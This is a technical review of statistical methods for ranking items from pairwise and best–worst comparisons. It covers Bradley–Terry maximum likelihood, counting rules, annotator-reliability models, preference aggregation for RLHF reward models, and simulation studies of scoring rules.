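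The data can violate the condition even if every item has both won and lost. Suppose S had beaten W in all ten votes instead of nine. A and S would each still have beaten the other, as would W and B, but neither W nor B would have beaten A or S. The fit would push the two groups infinitely far apart. If the true probabilities are 0.9, 0.4 and 0.6, about 36% of repetitions of the four-joke experiment have no finite estimate.

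Bong and Rinaldo also worked out when a planned set of comparisons is likely to meet Ford's condition. Each link in the comparison graph gets a weight equal to its number of votes times p(1 − p), where p is the probability that one item beats the other. Votes on lopsided pairs add little weight because they will probably all go the same way. The weighted graph's algebraic connectivity, λ₂, is small when a few light links hold large parts of the graph together. If λ₂ is at least 2 log n for n items, Ford's condition fails with probability at most 2/√n, or about 6% for 1,000 items. Infinite scores can therefore result from too few votes, a bottleneck in the graph, or items that differ too much in quality.

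### Adding a prior

A prior removes the infinities. The usual choice is a normal distribution centered on zero, which subtracts a penalty proportional to the square of each score from the logarithm of the likelihood. Statisticians also call this ridge regularization. Suppose an item has beaten an opponent, whose score is fixed at 0, in two votes out of two. With a standard normal prior, the best score s maximizes

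2 log P(win) − s²/2

where P(win) is the Bradley–Terry probability of a win. Setting the slope to zero gives s = 2/(1 + exp(s)), and the solution is about 0.675. Ten wins out of ten would give 1.63. The prior thus distinguishes a short unbeaten run from a long one, which neither counting nor plain maximum likelihood can do. It also keeps an item with two lucky wins from outranking a proven one. An item with 69 wins in 70 votes against the same opponent gets 2.85, although its counting score is below that of the item with two wins out of two.

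The prior also shrinks differences that the data support only weakly. In the four-joke example, a standard normal prior on every score reduces A's lead over B from 1.39 to 0.44, and A's predicted chance of beating B from 80% to 61%. A still ranks first, but B moves back above A if the prior's standard deviation is below about 0.44.

This reversal can also occur outside the example. A very narrow prior holds all the scores close to zero, where the logistic function is nearly straight and every opponent counts as equally strong. Each score is then proportional to wins minus losses. As the prior narrows, regularized maximum likelihood therefore moves from the plain estimate to a form of counting, and the opponents' estimated strengths have less effect on each score.

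The penalties used in theoretical analyses can be strong at practical dataset sizes. The one that Chen, Fan and colleagues analyzed grows with the square root of the number of comparisons per item, so its influence relative to the data shrinks as comparisons accumulate. They leave its constant unspecified, but if it were 1, the penalty for 1,000 items with 70 comparisons each would act as a prior with a standard deviation of only about 0.2.

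### How few comparisons are enough

Most of the theory assumes that each pair of items is compared with the same probability, independently of the other pairs, so the comparisons form an Erdős–Rényi random graph. Such a graph is likely to be connected only if the average item has more than about log n opponents, which is about 7 for 1,000 items. At that density, the expected number of items with no comparisons is one. A designer can avoid this by giving every item the same number of opponents.

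Maximum likelihood can still give infinite scores when the comparison graph is connected, because an item that never loses or never wins has no finite estimate. Suppose 1,000 equally good items have an average of 7 random opponents each, with one vote per pair. Around 30 items will finish without a loss and around 30 without a win. An item loses only half its comparisons on average, so it takes an average of about 14 opponents per item to bring the expected number without a loss down to one.

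An estimator is uniformly consistent if its largest error over all the items shrinks to zero as the number of items grows. This is hard to prove because each new item adds another score to estimate. Gordon Simons and Yi-Ching Yao proved it for the Bradley–Terry model in 1999 for designs that compare every pair. Han, Xu and Chen (2020), in *A General Pairwise Comparison Model for Extremely Sparse Networks*, proved it for n items with an average number of opponents only on the order of (log n)³. Their result covers the Thurstone–Mosteller model as well as Bradley–Terry.

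The gap between log n and (log n)³, though small in theory, is large in practice. For 1,000 items, (log n)³ is about 330, a third of the list. For a million items it is about 2,600, or 0.3%. These figures give only an idea of scale, because the theorems leave the constants unspecified. *Partial Recovery for Top-k Ranking* (Chen, Gao and Zhang, 2020) closed the gap for Bradley–Terry by proving that plain maximum likelihood, with no prior or penalty, is uniformly consistent once the number of opponents exceeds a sufficiently large multiple of log n and the votes per item grow faster than log n. Chen, Fan and colleagues had shown this for the regularized estimate and left open whether the penalty was necessary.

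These guarantees at the lowest densities assume that the range of true scores stays bounded as the list grows. If the range is very wide, many votes only confirm that a very good item beats a very bad one.

### The shape of the graph

Two projects with the same number of votes can differ greatly in accuracy. *Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons in General Graphs and Graphs with Locality* (Chen, 2023) explains this by treating the comparison graph as an electrical circuit. Each link is a resistor with resistance 1/(np(1 − p)), which is also the variance of the estimate from that pair alone. The effective resistance between two items is the resistance measured between them with the whole circuit in place. With enough votes, it is approximately the variance of their estimated score difference.

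Resistances in series add up, which is why the errors accumulated along the chain from A to B. Parallel paths reduce the total resistance, so every additional path between two items makes their comparison more precise, even if it passes through several other items.

Bottlenecks are the main danger. Suppose a collection consists of two large groups, with thousands of votes inside each group but only five between them, all on evenly matched pairs. Those five votes have a combined resistance of at least 0.8, so the standard error for any two items in different groups is at least about 0.89. More votes within the groups cannot bring it below that. *ℓ∞-Bounds of the MLE in the BTL Model under General Comparison Graphs* (2021) uses such graphs, called barbells, as well as "islands", which are fully compared groups that share a few items. Counting does worse on such data. Each vote inside a group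 adds equal numbers of wins and losses to that group, so a group of very good items and a group of very bad ones both have average counting scores near zero.

A graph can be far from complete without having a bottleneck. Chen considers items arranged in a line, each compared only with items at most r places away. If r is at least on the order of √n, estimating the difference between two distant items is nearly as easy as estimating it between two neighbors. For 1,000 items, √n is about 32, so an item in the middle could have about 64 possible opponents out of 999.

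Counting can fail completely when each item is compared only with its neighbors in quality, as when a tournament matches players of similar strength. An item away from the ends of the order has as many slightly better opponents as slightly worse ones. If the scores are evenly spaced, its expected win rate is 0.5 wherever it stands, so the counts can distinguish only the items near the ends. Maximum likelihood can recover the whole order from the small differences between neighbors. Close matches even help it, because a vote on an evenly matched pair carries nearly three times as much information as a vote on a pair that splits 90 to 10.

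Chen's guarantee required many votes on each link, and other results for general graphs limited how uneven the graph could be. Han, Luo and Xu (2026), in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*, removed most of these restrictions in October 2026. They proved that, with high probability and for all pairs at once, the error in the estimated difference between i and j is at most a constant times

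√(Rᵢⱼ log n) + (log n)²/λ₂

Here Rᵢⱼ is the effective resistance between the two items, and λ₂ is the algebraic connectivity of the weighted graph. The result requires a bounded range of scores and a λ₂ that grows faster than (log n)². It holds even if some items have far more comparisons than others. When each pair has its own probability of being included, the requirement depends only on the lowest of these probabilities, which must be large enough to give each item more than about (log n)² opponents. For 1,000 items, (log n)² is about 48.

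In a well-connected graph with one vote per pair, the effective resistance between two items before weighting by p(1 − p) is close to 1/dᵢ + 1/dⱼ, where dᵢ and dⱼ are their numbers of opponents. For evenly matched items, the variance of the estimated score difference is about four times this sum. The standard error is therefore about 0.76 for two items with 14 opponents each and about 0.34 for two items with 70 each. A score difference of 0.76 gives the higher-scoring item a 68% chance of winning, so 14 votes per item cannot reliably separate items of similar quality.

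The second term in the bound cannot simply be dropped. Han, Luo and Xu give an example in which two items each meet every other item L times, while the others never meet one another. The two items have scores of log 2 and −log 2, and all the others have 0. Maximum likelihood overstates the gap between the two by about 3/(4L) on average, while the random error is about 3/√((n − 2)L). With 10,000 other items and L = 100, the bias is 0.0075 and the random error only 0.003. More opponents reduce the random error but not the bias, because each one adds another score to estimate from only 2L votes. Both errors are tiny next to the true gap of 1.39, but a confidence interval that ignored the bias would usually miss the true gap.

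### The case for counting

So far the comparison has favored maximum likelihood, at least when the choice model is right. Shah and Wainwright (2015), in *Simple, Robust and Optimal Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons*, argue for counting. They assume no choice model, so the probability that one item beats another need not come from any latent scores. If each vote comes from a randomly drawn annotator, the goal is to find the k items with the highest Borda scores.

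Their estimator ranks the items by their total number of wins. They call it the Copeland method, but it counts every vote, unlike the rule of that name that counts majority contests. Each pair gets r opportunities for a comparison, and each opportunity produces one with probability p, so an item receives about npr comparisons. Nobody uses earlier votes to choose later pairs. Let Δ be the difference between the Borda scores of the items ranked k and k + 1. Counting finds exactly the right k items, with an error probability of at most 1/n¹⁴, whenever

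Δ ≥ 8 √(log n / (npr))

The proof compares an item in the top k with one outside it. The better item's expected lead in wins is at least nprΔ, while the random fluctuation in that lead grows only like √(npr). With enough comparisons, the lead exceeds the fluctuation by so much that even one reversed pair among all the items is unlikely.

Shah and Wainwright also prove that if the 8 is replaced by 1/7, every estimator fails at least one time in seven on some set of probabilities, even if the probabilities must come from a Bradley–Terry model. Counting is therefore optimal up to a constant factor. *On Top-k Selection from m-wise Partial Rankings via Borda Counting* (2022) extends this kind of analysis from pairs to partial rankings of larger sets, also with upper and lower bounds on the error.

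The theorem doesn't rule out another method that needs about 3,000 times fewer comparisons than the guarantee for counting. Its constants, 8 and 1/7, differ by a factor of 56, and the number of comparisons needed depends on the square of that factor. A difference in Borda scores cannot exceed 1, so the guarantee applies only when each item has at least 64 log n comparisons, or about 400 for a list of 500 items. Counting may work well with far fewer, but this theorem does not prove it.

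Shah and Wainwright compared counting with Spectral MLE in simulations where the task was to find the top 125 of 500 items. Spectral MLE computes rough scores from a random walk over the items, then refines them one at a time using the likelihood. Both methods made no errors when the votes followed a Bradley–Terry or Thurstone model. Counting also made none when one item broke the pattern by beating the top quarter of items and losing to the rest, or when two groups of people had opposite preferences. Spectral MLE often failed in these cases, and it took about 100,000 times as long as counting.

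These simulations are little evidence against maximum likelihood itself. They compared every pair equally often, and in such a balanced design a full Bradley–Terry fit ranks the items exactly as counting does, whatever the votes. The failures must therefore come from how Spectral MLE approximates the fit. The definition of success also favored counting, since the correct top 125 were the items with the highest Borda scores.

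The same paper tested counting on three small Amazon Mechanical Turk datasets with known right answers. Workers judged which of two pairs of cities was farther apart, which of two piano notes was higher, and which of two texts had more spelling mistakes. The datasets had 16, 10 and 8 items, with 408, 265 and 184 comparisons, and between 17% and 40% of the answers were wrong. Counting found the top quarter of the items more accurately than Spectral MLE, both on the full data and on subsets of it. This is better evidence that counting tolerates real errors, because the right answers were known independently of the votes. But the datasets had very few items, the pairs were random, and the comparison was again not with a full maximum likelihood fit.

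### Why both can be optimal

Chen, Fan and colleagues proved that regularized maximum likelihood is also optimal up to a constant for finding the top k items. The two optimality results are compatible with the table above, in which counting was much less accurate, because the results and the table concern different ways of collecting votes.

Shah and Wainwright spread the votes over all pairs. When votes are scarce, nearly every vote on an item involves a new opponent, so both kinds of luck shrink together as votes are added. Chen, Fan and colleagues choose a random subset of pairs and collect L votes on each. When there are few pairs and L is large, further votes do not reduce the luck in opponents. Maximum likelihood keeps improving but counting stops improving, as in the last row of the table. Chen, Fan and colleagues call this the most challenging setting of their model and point out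 that Shah and Wainwright's sampling scheme is far from it.

Counting is also "optimal" only up to a constant factor, and that factor matters to anyone paying for votes. In the earlier example with 70 opponents and one vote each, counting needs about 1.7 times as many votes as maximum likelihood for the same accuracy, if the opponents' scores are known. With 14 opponents and five votes each, the factor is 4.4.

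These differences can also disappear in worst-case analyses. Shah and Wainwright's proof of the limit uses items with only two levels of quality, very close together. Almost every comparison is then nearly even, so it hardly matters which opponents an item is compared with, and knowing their scores gives little advantage. Chen, Gao and Zhang found the same effect when they compared maximum likelihood with the spectral method, which scores items by the random walk alone. An earlier simulation with only two score levels had found the two methods almost equally good at picking the top items. When the scores varied more, maximum likelihood did better every time, usually by a wide margin. Chen, Gao and Zhang proved that maximum likelihood's constant is the best possible for Bradley–Terry data and that the spectral method's is worse whenever the scores are spread out.

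Their result assumes that the Bradley–Terry model is true, while Shah and Wainwright's assumes only that the pairs are a fair sample. A project that collects single votes on many random pairs loses little by counting and doesn't have to rely on a model. If it collects repeated votes on a few opponents per item, or matches items of similar quality, it needs the model to correct for the uneven comparisons.

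## What each estimator measures when annotators err or disagree

Most of the calculations so far have treated each vote as a noisy reading of scores that everyone shares. Careless answers compress the estimated scores, and modeling each annotator's reliability can correct some of that compression. Real disagreement is harder to handle because there are no shared scores to recover. Counting and maximum likelihood still produce a ranking, but they are then voting rules, and which item ranks first can depend on how the votes are prepared.

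### Careless answers

Suppose annotators answer a fraction e of the questions at random. If attentive people prefer A to B with probability p, A's expected share of all the votes is

(1 − e)p + e/2

The distance from one half is now 1 − e times what it was. A counting score is twice the average of these distances, so if 20% of answers are random, every expected counting score shrinks by 20%. The order and relative spacing of the items stay the same.

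Logistic scores shrink unevenly. A few wrong votes hardly affect the estimate for a close pair, but they matter a lot when one item should almost always win:

| True score gap | Attentive vote share | Share with 20% random answers | Fitted gap | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.41 | 60% | 58% | 0.32 | 20% |
| 1.47 | 81% | 75% | 1.10 | 25% |
| 2.94 | 95% | 86% | 1.82 | 38% |
| 6.00 | 99.8% | 89.8% | 2.18 | 64% |

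The shrunken gaps are also no longer additive. If A's true score is 1.47 above B's and B's is 1.47 above C's, the gaps estimated from votes on those two pairs sum to about 2.2, but the gap estimated from direct votes on A against C is 1.82, so no set of Bradley–Terry scores fits all three pairs.

Random answers can change the order of the items in a sparse design, but not in a balanced one, where they move all the win totals towards the average in the same proportion. In a sparse chain of four items, for example, attentive people might prefer A to S 20% of the time, S to W 95% and W to B 20%. The true scores then put A ahead of B by 0.17. If a fifth of the answers are random, the large gap between S and W shrinks more than the other two, and a Bradley–Terry fit puts B ahead by 0.28. Collecting more votes would not correct this order, but would make it look more certain.

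Random answers also increase the number of votes needed to detect a difference between close items. If a fraction e of answers is random, the number grows by a factor of 1/(1 − e)², which is 1.56 when e is 0.2.

Counting is no longer robust to careless votes when some items get more of them than others, which is likely if only a few people judge each item. An item that attentive annotators would choose 80% of the time is chosen only 62% of the time if its annotators guess on 60% of the questions. It then ranks below an item that attentive annotators chose 70% of the time.

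### Estimating reliability along with the scores

A model can allow for this by estimating how reliable each annotator is. An early example is Crowd-BT (Chen et al., 2013). According to *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer, 2025), Crowd-BT gives each annotator a parameter that scales the influence of their answers, puts normal priors on the items and the annotators, and fits the model by gradient steps, which may fail to converge.

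Their own model, BBQ, assumes that annotator r makes a real judgment with probability qᵣ and otherwise flips a coin:

P(r ranks i above j) = qᵣ P(i beats j) + (1 − qᵣ)/2

The difficulty is that nobody knows which answers were coin flips. BBQ handles this with expectation–maximization, an algorithm that alternates between guessing the missing information and refitting the model. It starts with provisional scores and reliabilities. For each answer, it then computes the probability that the answer was a real judgment:

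γ = qᵣy / (qᵣy + (1 − qᵣ)/2)

Here y is the current Bradley–Terry probability of the annotator's choice. Suppose an annotator has a reliability of 0.8. If they choose an item that the model expects to win 90% of the time, γ is 0.88. If they choose its opponent, γ is 0.44, so the surprising answer counts for half as much. For an annotator with a reliability of 0.2, the two values are 0.31 and 0.05.

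The algorithm then sets each annotator's reliability to the average γ of their answers, adjusted for a prior. It also moves the item scores a step towards a Bradley–Terry fit in which each answer counts as γ votes instead of one, again with a prior. If the annotator with reliability 0.8 made the expected choice in seven of ten such comparisons, their reliability would fall to 0.75 in the first round. With the item scores held fixed, it would settle at 0.5, where the model predicts seven such choices in ten. No round makes the fit worse, but the algorithm can stop at a solution that is better than nearby ones but not the best overall.

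Win totals are no longer sufficient for this model, because the weight of a win depends on who gave it.

Aczel and colleagues tested BBQ on comparisons of compressed images, made by raters screened for quality and by unscreened raters. They resampled the votes many times and checked how often each method picked the same top item as it had on the full data. With unscreened raters, BBQ did so 62% of the time, Crowd-BT 33% and a Bayesian Bradley–Terry model without reliabilities 24%. With screened raters, all three exceeded 98%. The methods differed much less on full rankings, with Kendall's τ, a rank correlation, between 0.848 and 0.856 for the unscreened raters. These figures measure stability. In the one check on accuracy, only BBQ ranked the reference image first on the unscreened data.

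Reliability models need annotators who judge the same items. Suppose only one person compared A with B, and chose A six times out of ten. Like a 60–40 split among 100 people, this could mean a small gap between the items' scores or a lot of guessing. Other people's answers about the same items can separate the two explanations. If everyone guesses equally often, the only remaining clue is that the estimated gaps between A and B and between B and C do not sum to the estimated gap between A and C.

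Each annotator also has to answer enough questions for their reliability to be estimated. Even if the right answers are obvious, an estimate from ten questions has a standard error of about 0.19 when the true reliability is 0.8. Crowd-BT did not converge with only one or two raters, and Aczel and colleagues attribute its weaker results on the full image data to raters who made fewer than 40 comparisons each.

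### When a minority looks careless

These models estimate annotators' reliability from their agreement with the consensus, so people with an unusual opinion can be scored as careless. Suppose 100 people compare A with B several times each. Seventy choose A every time and thirty choose B every time. A plain Bradley–Terry fit gives A a 70% chance of winning. BBQ's likelihood is highest when the seventy have a reliability of 1, the thirty have a reliability of 0, meaning they answer at random, and A's lead is as large as the prior allows. The geometric mean probability of the answers rises from 0.54 to 0.81, so BBQ fits much better by the usual standard, even though it treats thirty perfectly consistent people as guessing.

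In the image data, raters' estimated reliability correlated with their agreement with the final ranking, at 0.55 for screened raters and 0.72 for unscreened ones. Aczel and colleagues count this as validation. But the model computes reliability from agreement with its own scores, so the correlation would appear whether the raters who disagreed were careless or had different tastes.

Some unscreened raters agreed with the final ranking less than half the time. Guessing should produce agreement about half the time, so a rater who falls well below that over many questions has probably misread the instructions or has different tastes in images. BBQ gives both kinds of rater a low reliability and cannot distinguish them. Check questions and repeated questions avoid this problem because they do not depend on shared tastes.

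### Two groups with different favorites

Now suppose that all annotators judge carefully. Of three answers to a question, 55% of annotators rank them X, Y, Z from best to worst, and 45% rank them Y, Z, X. X beats both Y and Z by 55 to 45, and everyone prefers Y to Z.

| Answer | Majority contests won | Borda score | Bradley–Terry score |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2 | 0.55 | 0 |
| Y | 1 | 0.725 | 0.53 |
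| Z | 0 | 0.225 | −0.99 |

With equal numbers of votes on each pair, counting and a pooled Bradley–Terry fit both rank Y first, as the theorem on balanced designs implies. Y ranks first because its unanimous win over Z outweighs its narrow loss to X. It stays first until the group that prefers X exceeds two thirds of annotators.

The fitted scores imply that 63% of people prefer Y to X, although only 45% do. Neither more votes nor a prior would correct this. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) proves that with a normal prior, each item's observed win rate equals its fitted win rate plus a constant times its score. Both terms rise with the score, so ranking items by score still gives the same order as ranking them by observed win rate.

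Taking a majority vote on each pair before fitting makes the fit rank items by their number of majority wins, as Copeland's rule does. X ranks first with two wins. Because X loses none of the majority votes, the likelihood has no finite maximum.

Majority labels also make the result sensitive to small changes. If the group that prefers X shrank from 55% to 49%, Y would win both its contests. Finding the majority also takes many votes when the split is close. With 55% preferring X, most members of a randomly chosen panel of five would prefer X to Y only 59% of the time.

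The distinction matters for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers fit a reward model to people's comparisons and then train a language model to produce answers that score highly. RLHF datasets often hold only one person's label for each pair. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) argues that this explains why RLHF works well despite its theoretical faults. Every pair is then unanimous, and a Bradley–Terry fit gives the highest score to an answer that wins all its comparisons, if there is one. The paper calls this benefit largely incidental, since developers collect single labels to save money, and recommends using majority labels when several people judge each pair.

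But a single label is an unreliable guide to what the majority prefers. If a different random person labels each pair in the example, X wins both its comparisons only 30% of the time, Y wins both of its 45% of the time, and the labels form a cycle the remaining 25% of the time. So X, the answer the majority prefers, is less likely to come out on top than Y. A reward model that learns from many similar pairs also tends to average over their labels, which moves its scores back towards the population shares and the Borda ranking.

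### The choice of alternatives

Y leads only because Z is in the comparison. If people had compared only X and Y, X would have won by 55 to 45. Adding Z doesn't change anyone's preference between X and Y, and nobody prefers Z to Y.

The reversal depends on Z's share of the pool. Against Z, Y does 45 percentage points better than X. Against any other opponent in the pool, X does 5 points better than Y, if a comparison between identical answers counts as a tie. Y therefore has the higher Borda score exactly when Z makes up more than 10% of the pool. With one copy of each answer, Z makes up a third of the pool, so Y scores higher than X. With nine near-identical versions of X, Z is one answer in eleven, so X comes first. Copeland's rule would put X or one of its copies first in all these cases.

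Near-duplicates are common when a language model writes the answers, because it produces many paraphrases of the same few ideas. Halpern and colleagues point out that the number of paraphrases then reflects how developers sampled and filtered the answers more than what people want.

Procaccia and colleagues call an estimator robust to approximate clones if adding a close enough copy of an item changes the other scores as little as we like and gives the copy nearly the same score as the original. They prove that maximum likelihood with a normal prior lacks this property, even if the vote shares for every pair are known exactly.

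Their remedy is to weight each answer by how much of the space of possible answers it represents. In practice, a program would first turn each text into a list of numbers, so that similar texts are close together. An answer's weight is the share of the space that is closer to it than to any other answer in the dataset, and each comparison counts in proportion to the product of its two answers' weights. Suppose the space is a square with sides of length 1, with answers at three of its corners. The middle answer gets a weight of 0.25 and the other two get 0.375 each. If a near-copy is added at a distance of 0.1 from one of the other two, the combined weight of that answer and its near-copy is 0.42, up from 0.375 for the answer alone. If all answers counted equally, their share would rise from a third to a half.

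Procaccia and colleagues illustrated the problem with descriptions of Paris that focused on food, art or romance. A language model wrote the descriptions and simulated three types of annotator with different interests. A reward model trained in the standard way gave romance the highest average score, but art came first after the researchers added near-duplicate descriptions. The weighted version gave each topic about the same score with and without the near-duplicates. The researchers say the experiment does not show how often duplicates cause trouble in real data.

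The weights also depend on how the program turns text into numbers and on which answers count as possible. Halpern and colleagues note that developers must now decide when two answers are similar, rather than find every duplicate.

### A compromise, or a lost majority

There is a reasonable case for choosing Y, because everyone ranks it first or second, while 45% rank X last. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda rule as favoring broad acceptability over narrow majority support, so it tends to rank polarizing answers lower. If an AI system has to give everyone the same answer, it may be sensible to avoid one that nearly half of them like least.

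The opposite view is that most people's first choice should win. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example in which three people rank three colors blue, red, green and two rank them red, green, blue. Red gets seven pairwise wins, blue six and green two, so RLHF would favor red even though a majority likes blue best, which the paper calls counterintuitive. Counting pairwise wins can also favor an inoffensive answer over one that some people love and others hate.

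Whichever view is right, few developers make the choice deliberately. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, observe that preference training applies a rule like Borda's even when developers intend to stay neutral.

Neither maximum likelihood nor best–worst counting gives the smaller group a share of the outcome. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) considers two groups of almost equal size that prefer different answers. A system trained to maximize the score without any constraint will always give the slightly larger group's answer. The paper proposes giving each answer with a probability that reflects how many people rank it first.

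Pairwise votes do not always determine how many people rank each answer first. Suppose half of a population ranks the answers X, Y, Z and half ranks them Z, Y, X. Every pair splits evenly, and nobody ranks Y first. If the halves instead rank them Y, X, Z and Z, X, Y, every pair still splits evenly, but half the people rank Y first. Kim and colleagues therefore estimate the range of group sizes consistent with the votes. That range can be narrow, as in the 55–45 example. People who rank an answer first prefer it to both others, so at most 55% can rank X first, at most 45% can rank Y first and nobody can rank Z first. Because these limits add up to 100%, as the shares must, they are the exact shares.

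The votes also don't record how strongly people feel. If everyone's latent score for X is 0.20 higher than for Y, X gets 55% of the votes. X also gets 55% if its score is 2.31 higher than Y's for 60% of people and 4.60 lower for the other 40%, but then Y's average score is 0.45 higher. Procaccia and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always recover a mixed population's average scores from such votes, even with unlimited data and only two items and two types of annotator.

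### When items do not have scores of their own

Researchers in social choice theory, the study of voting rules, judge a rule by which axioms it satisfies. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) applies two such axioms to reward models. Pareto optimality requires that if everyone prefers one item to another, the first item ranks higher. Pairwise majority consistency requires that if some possible ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, the rule produces that ranking.

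When every item has its own free score and every pair is compared equally often, a Bradley–Terry fit satisfies Pareto optimality but fails pairwise majority consistency, as in the 55–45 example. But a reward model computes its scores from features of the text, so changing one item's score also changes others. Ge and colleagues proved that if the score is a weighted sum of fixed features, the fit can violate even Pareto optimality. Their result also covers many other loss functions.

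Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) give a small example of how this happens in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*. Suppose answers A, B and C each have two features, with values (1, 0), (0, 0) and (−0.1, 0.1). The only annotator weights the features 0.5 and 1, so their ranking is A, C, B. The model must choose two weights whose squares add up to 1.

A's wins over B and C both depend mainly on the first feature, so giving that feature nearly all the weight makes both results much more probable. B and C are so close together that getting their order right hardly improves the likelihood. The maximum-likelihood weights are therefore about 1.00 and 0.06, which put C slightly below B, even though the only comparison between them in the data favors C.

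Without the limit on the weights, the model could increase the second weight enough to order all three pairs correctly. But disagreement between annotators also limits the weights, because very large score differences would make the minority's votes extremely improbable. Disagreement about some answers can therefore reverse the estimated order of two others on which everyone agrees.

The problem can still occur with more flexible models. Hollender and Kraiczy proved this for scores that are polynomials of any fixed degree and for scores from small neural networks with one hidden layer of fixed width and limited parameters. Their proofs use examples built to fail, so they do not show how often the problem occurs in large reward models.

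Taking majority votes first gives linear models pairwise majority consistency, but Ge and colleagues proved that no linear rule that uses only the majority's choice on each pair can guarantee Pareto optimality. They designed another rule that satisfies both axioms. It ranks items from the top down. For each place, it considers the items that some set of weights could put there without overruling a unanimous preference, and picks the one with the most majority wins. This requires knowing the majority's choice for every pair and which choices are unanimous, but sparse data give only uncertain evidence of both. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) offers a method that also accepts incomplete and cyclic preferences. The method violated the two axioms less often than a linear Bradley–Terry fit on both synthetic and real data.

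Hollender and Kraiczy instead study which comparisons to collect. Under their assumptions, a linear fit satisfies Pareto optimality if the feature differences between compared answers all have the same length and point equally often in every direction. For items with features, this is a counterpart of the balanced design for items with free scores. Neither design guarantees pairwise majority consistency.

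### How much the faults matter

The axioms come from elections, in which voters rank a fixed list of candidates. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (2024) argues that RLHF differs from this setting in ways that affect how the classical results apply. A language model can produce an almost unlimited number of answers, and people compare only a few of them. Ge and colleagues say they did not aim to outperform existing methods.

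Methods can also be judged by how much the answers they choose benefit people on average. Halpern and colleagues review results on distortion, the worst-case ratio of the best possible average benefit to the average benefit a method achieves. These results assume that each annotator's benefit from an answer lies between 0 and 1, and that their choices follow a Bradley–Terry model where η determines how consistently they pick the better answer. For large η, the distortion of the Borda winner is at least about η and at most on the order of η². If each annotator makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below about η/2.

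*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* reaches a more favorable conclusion about RLHF. It finds that the model after RLHF is nearly as useful on average as the best possible model if the answers people compare come from the same distribution as the model's answers before RLHF. Otherwise some loss is unavoidable, but it is moderate unless the two distributions are very different. The choice of answers to compare therefore matters here too, and developers can control it.

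An answer can have a high average score even when annotators disagree about its value. Halpern and colleagues compare an answer worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. The averages are equal, but someone who cares about fairness might prefer the first. One comparison per person cannot distinguish an indifferent population from an evenly split one, because both produce a 50–50 vote. Under certain assumptions about how preferences depend on the items' features, two comparisons per person are enough to identify the types of annotator in the population and how common each one is.

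## Simulations in which the true scores are known

With real annotators, nobody knows the true scores or whether they exist. In a simulation, the researcher sets the true scores and can measure error against them, but the results hold only for the kind of noise the researcher chose. A Bradley–Terry fit has an advantage if the simulated votes follow the Bradley–Terry model, and counting has one if the researcher measures success by Borda scores.

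### Five scoring rules for thousands of words

*Scoring best-worst data in unbalanced many-item designs* (Hollis, 2018) is the main simulation study of best–worst scaling on long lists. The psychologist Geoff Hollis wanted to score tens of thousands of words, and the existing scoring methods were too slow for that. He compared five quick rules, including the familiar best-minus-worst count and Lipovetsky and Conklin's closed form. The other three, Elo, Rescorla–Wagner and value scoring, break each answer into pairs (five for an answer about four items) and then update the items' scores one pair at a time.

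Elo gives each item a rating R. Before a comparison between i and j, it computes i's expected result and then moves i's rating towards the actual one:

Eᵢ = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rⱼ − Rᵢ)/400))

new Rᵢ = Rᵢ + K(S − Eᵢ)

Here S is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K sets the step size. According to bwsTools' *Elo Method to Calculate Aggregate Best-Worst Scores*, Hollis's settings start every item at 1000 and set K to 30. Because later comparisons affect the final rating more, the program goes through the data in 100 random orders and averages the results. It also adds two dummy items, one that beats everything and one that loses to everything, so every real item has at least one loss and one win.

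Elo corrects for an opponent's strength through the expected result. An item rated 1000 gains 15 points for beating another item rated 1000, 23 for beating one rated 1200, and 7 for beating one rated 800.

Elo's expected result is the Bradley–Terry probability in different units, with 400 rating points equal to a score difference of log 10, or 2.30. Each update is a small step towards scores that make the latest result more probable. Maximum likelihood repeats such steps until no step makes the results more probable, whereas Elo takes only one per comparison, so with few comparisons its ratings fall short of the true ones. If an item's score is close to the average of its opponents', Elo covers about 59% of the distance from the starting rating to the true one after 20 comparisons (8 appearances in sets of four) and 96% after 75 (30 appearances).

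This shortfall doesn't harm the ranking if it is the same for every item, but it can if some items have more comparisons than others. *Assessing novelty, feasibility and value of creative ideas with an unsupervised approach* used Elo with K = 16 and 10 to 28 matches per idea. At that K, an idea with 28 matches moves more than twice as far from the starting rating as an equally good idea with 10.

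The Rescorla–Wagner rule comes from a 1972 theory of learning, in which an expectation changes in proportion to how surprising the outcome is. Value scoring is a close relative. Each word has a value V between 0 and 1, and each pair moves it towards 1 after a win or towards 0 after a loss:

new V = V + a(S − V)

With a learning rate a of 0.1, a word at 0.5 moves to 0.55 after any win, because the formula does not include the opponent's value. Value scoring therefore does not correct for strong or weak opponents. It is a weighted win rate in which recent pairs count more. At that learning rate, one pass through the data gives scores only about as precise as an average over 19 pairs.

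Value scoring differs from best-minus-worst counting in one respect. Suppose one word appears in eight sets and is best in six and worst in two, while another also appears in eight and is best in four and unchosen in four. Both have a counting score of 0.5. The first has won 18 of its 24 pairs and the second 16 of its 20, so value scoring tends towards 0.75 for the first and 0.80 for the second. Under the maxdiff model this difference is just noise, but it could carry information if people choose in some other way.

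In Hollis's simulations and experiments, the new rules consistently did better than the rules researchers had previously used for long lists. Value scoring generally recovered the true scores best, though other rules sometimes beat it, depending on the noise and the distribution of the true scores. Value scoring ignores opponents, but this matters little when every word meets many randomly drawn opponents, because the luck of the draw mostly averages out. None of the five rules is a full maximum likelihood fit, so the study does not show whether such a fit would have done better.

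### How to build the sets

Hollis also recommended that every item appear equally often, that no two items appear together in more than one set, and that no set go to more than one participant. Each item is then compared with new opponents instead of the same ones repeatedly, which reduces the error from both the random choice of opponents and random variation in the votes. However, no two people answer the same question, so we cannot measure directly from the data how often people disagree about it.

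With sets of six and 30 appearances per item, the second rule requires a list of at least 151 items, because each item must appear with 150 different others.

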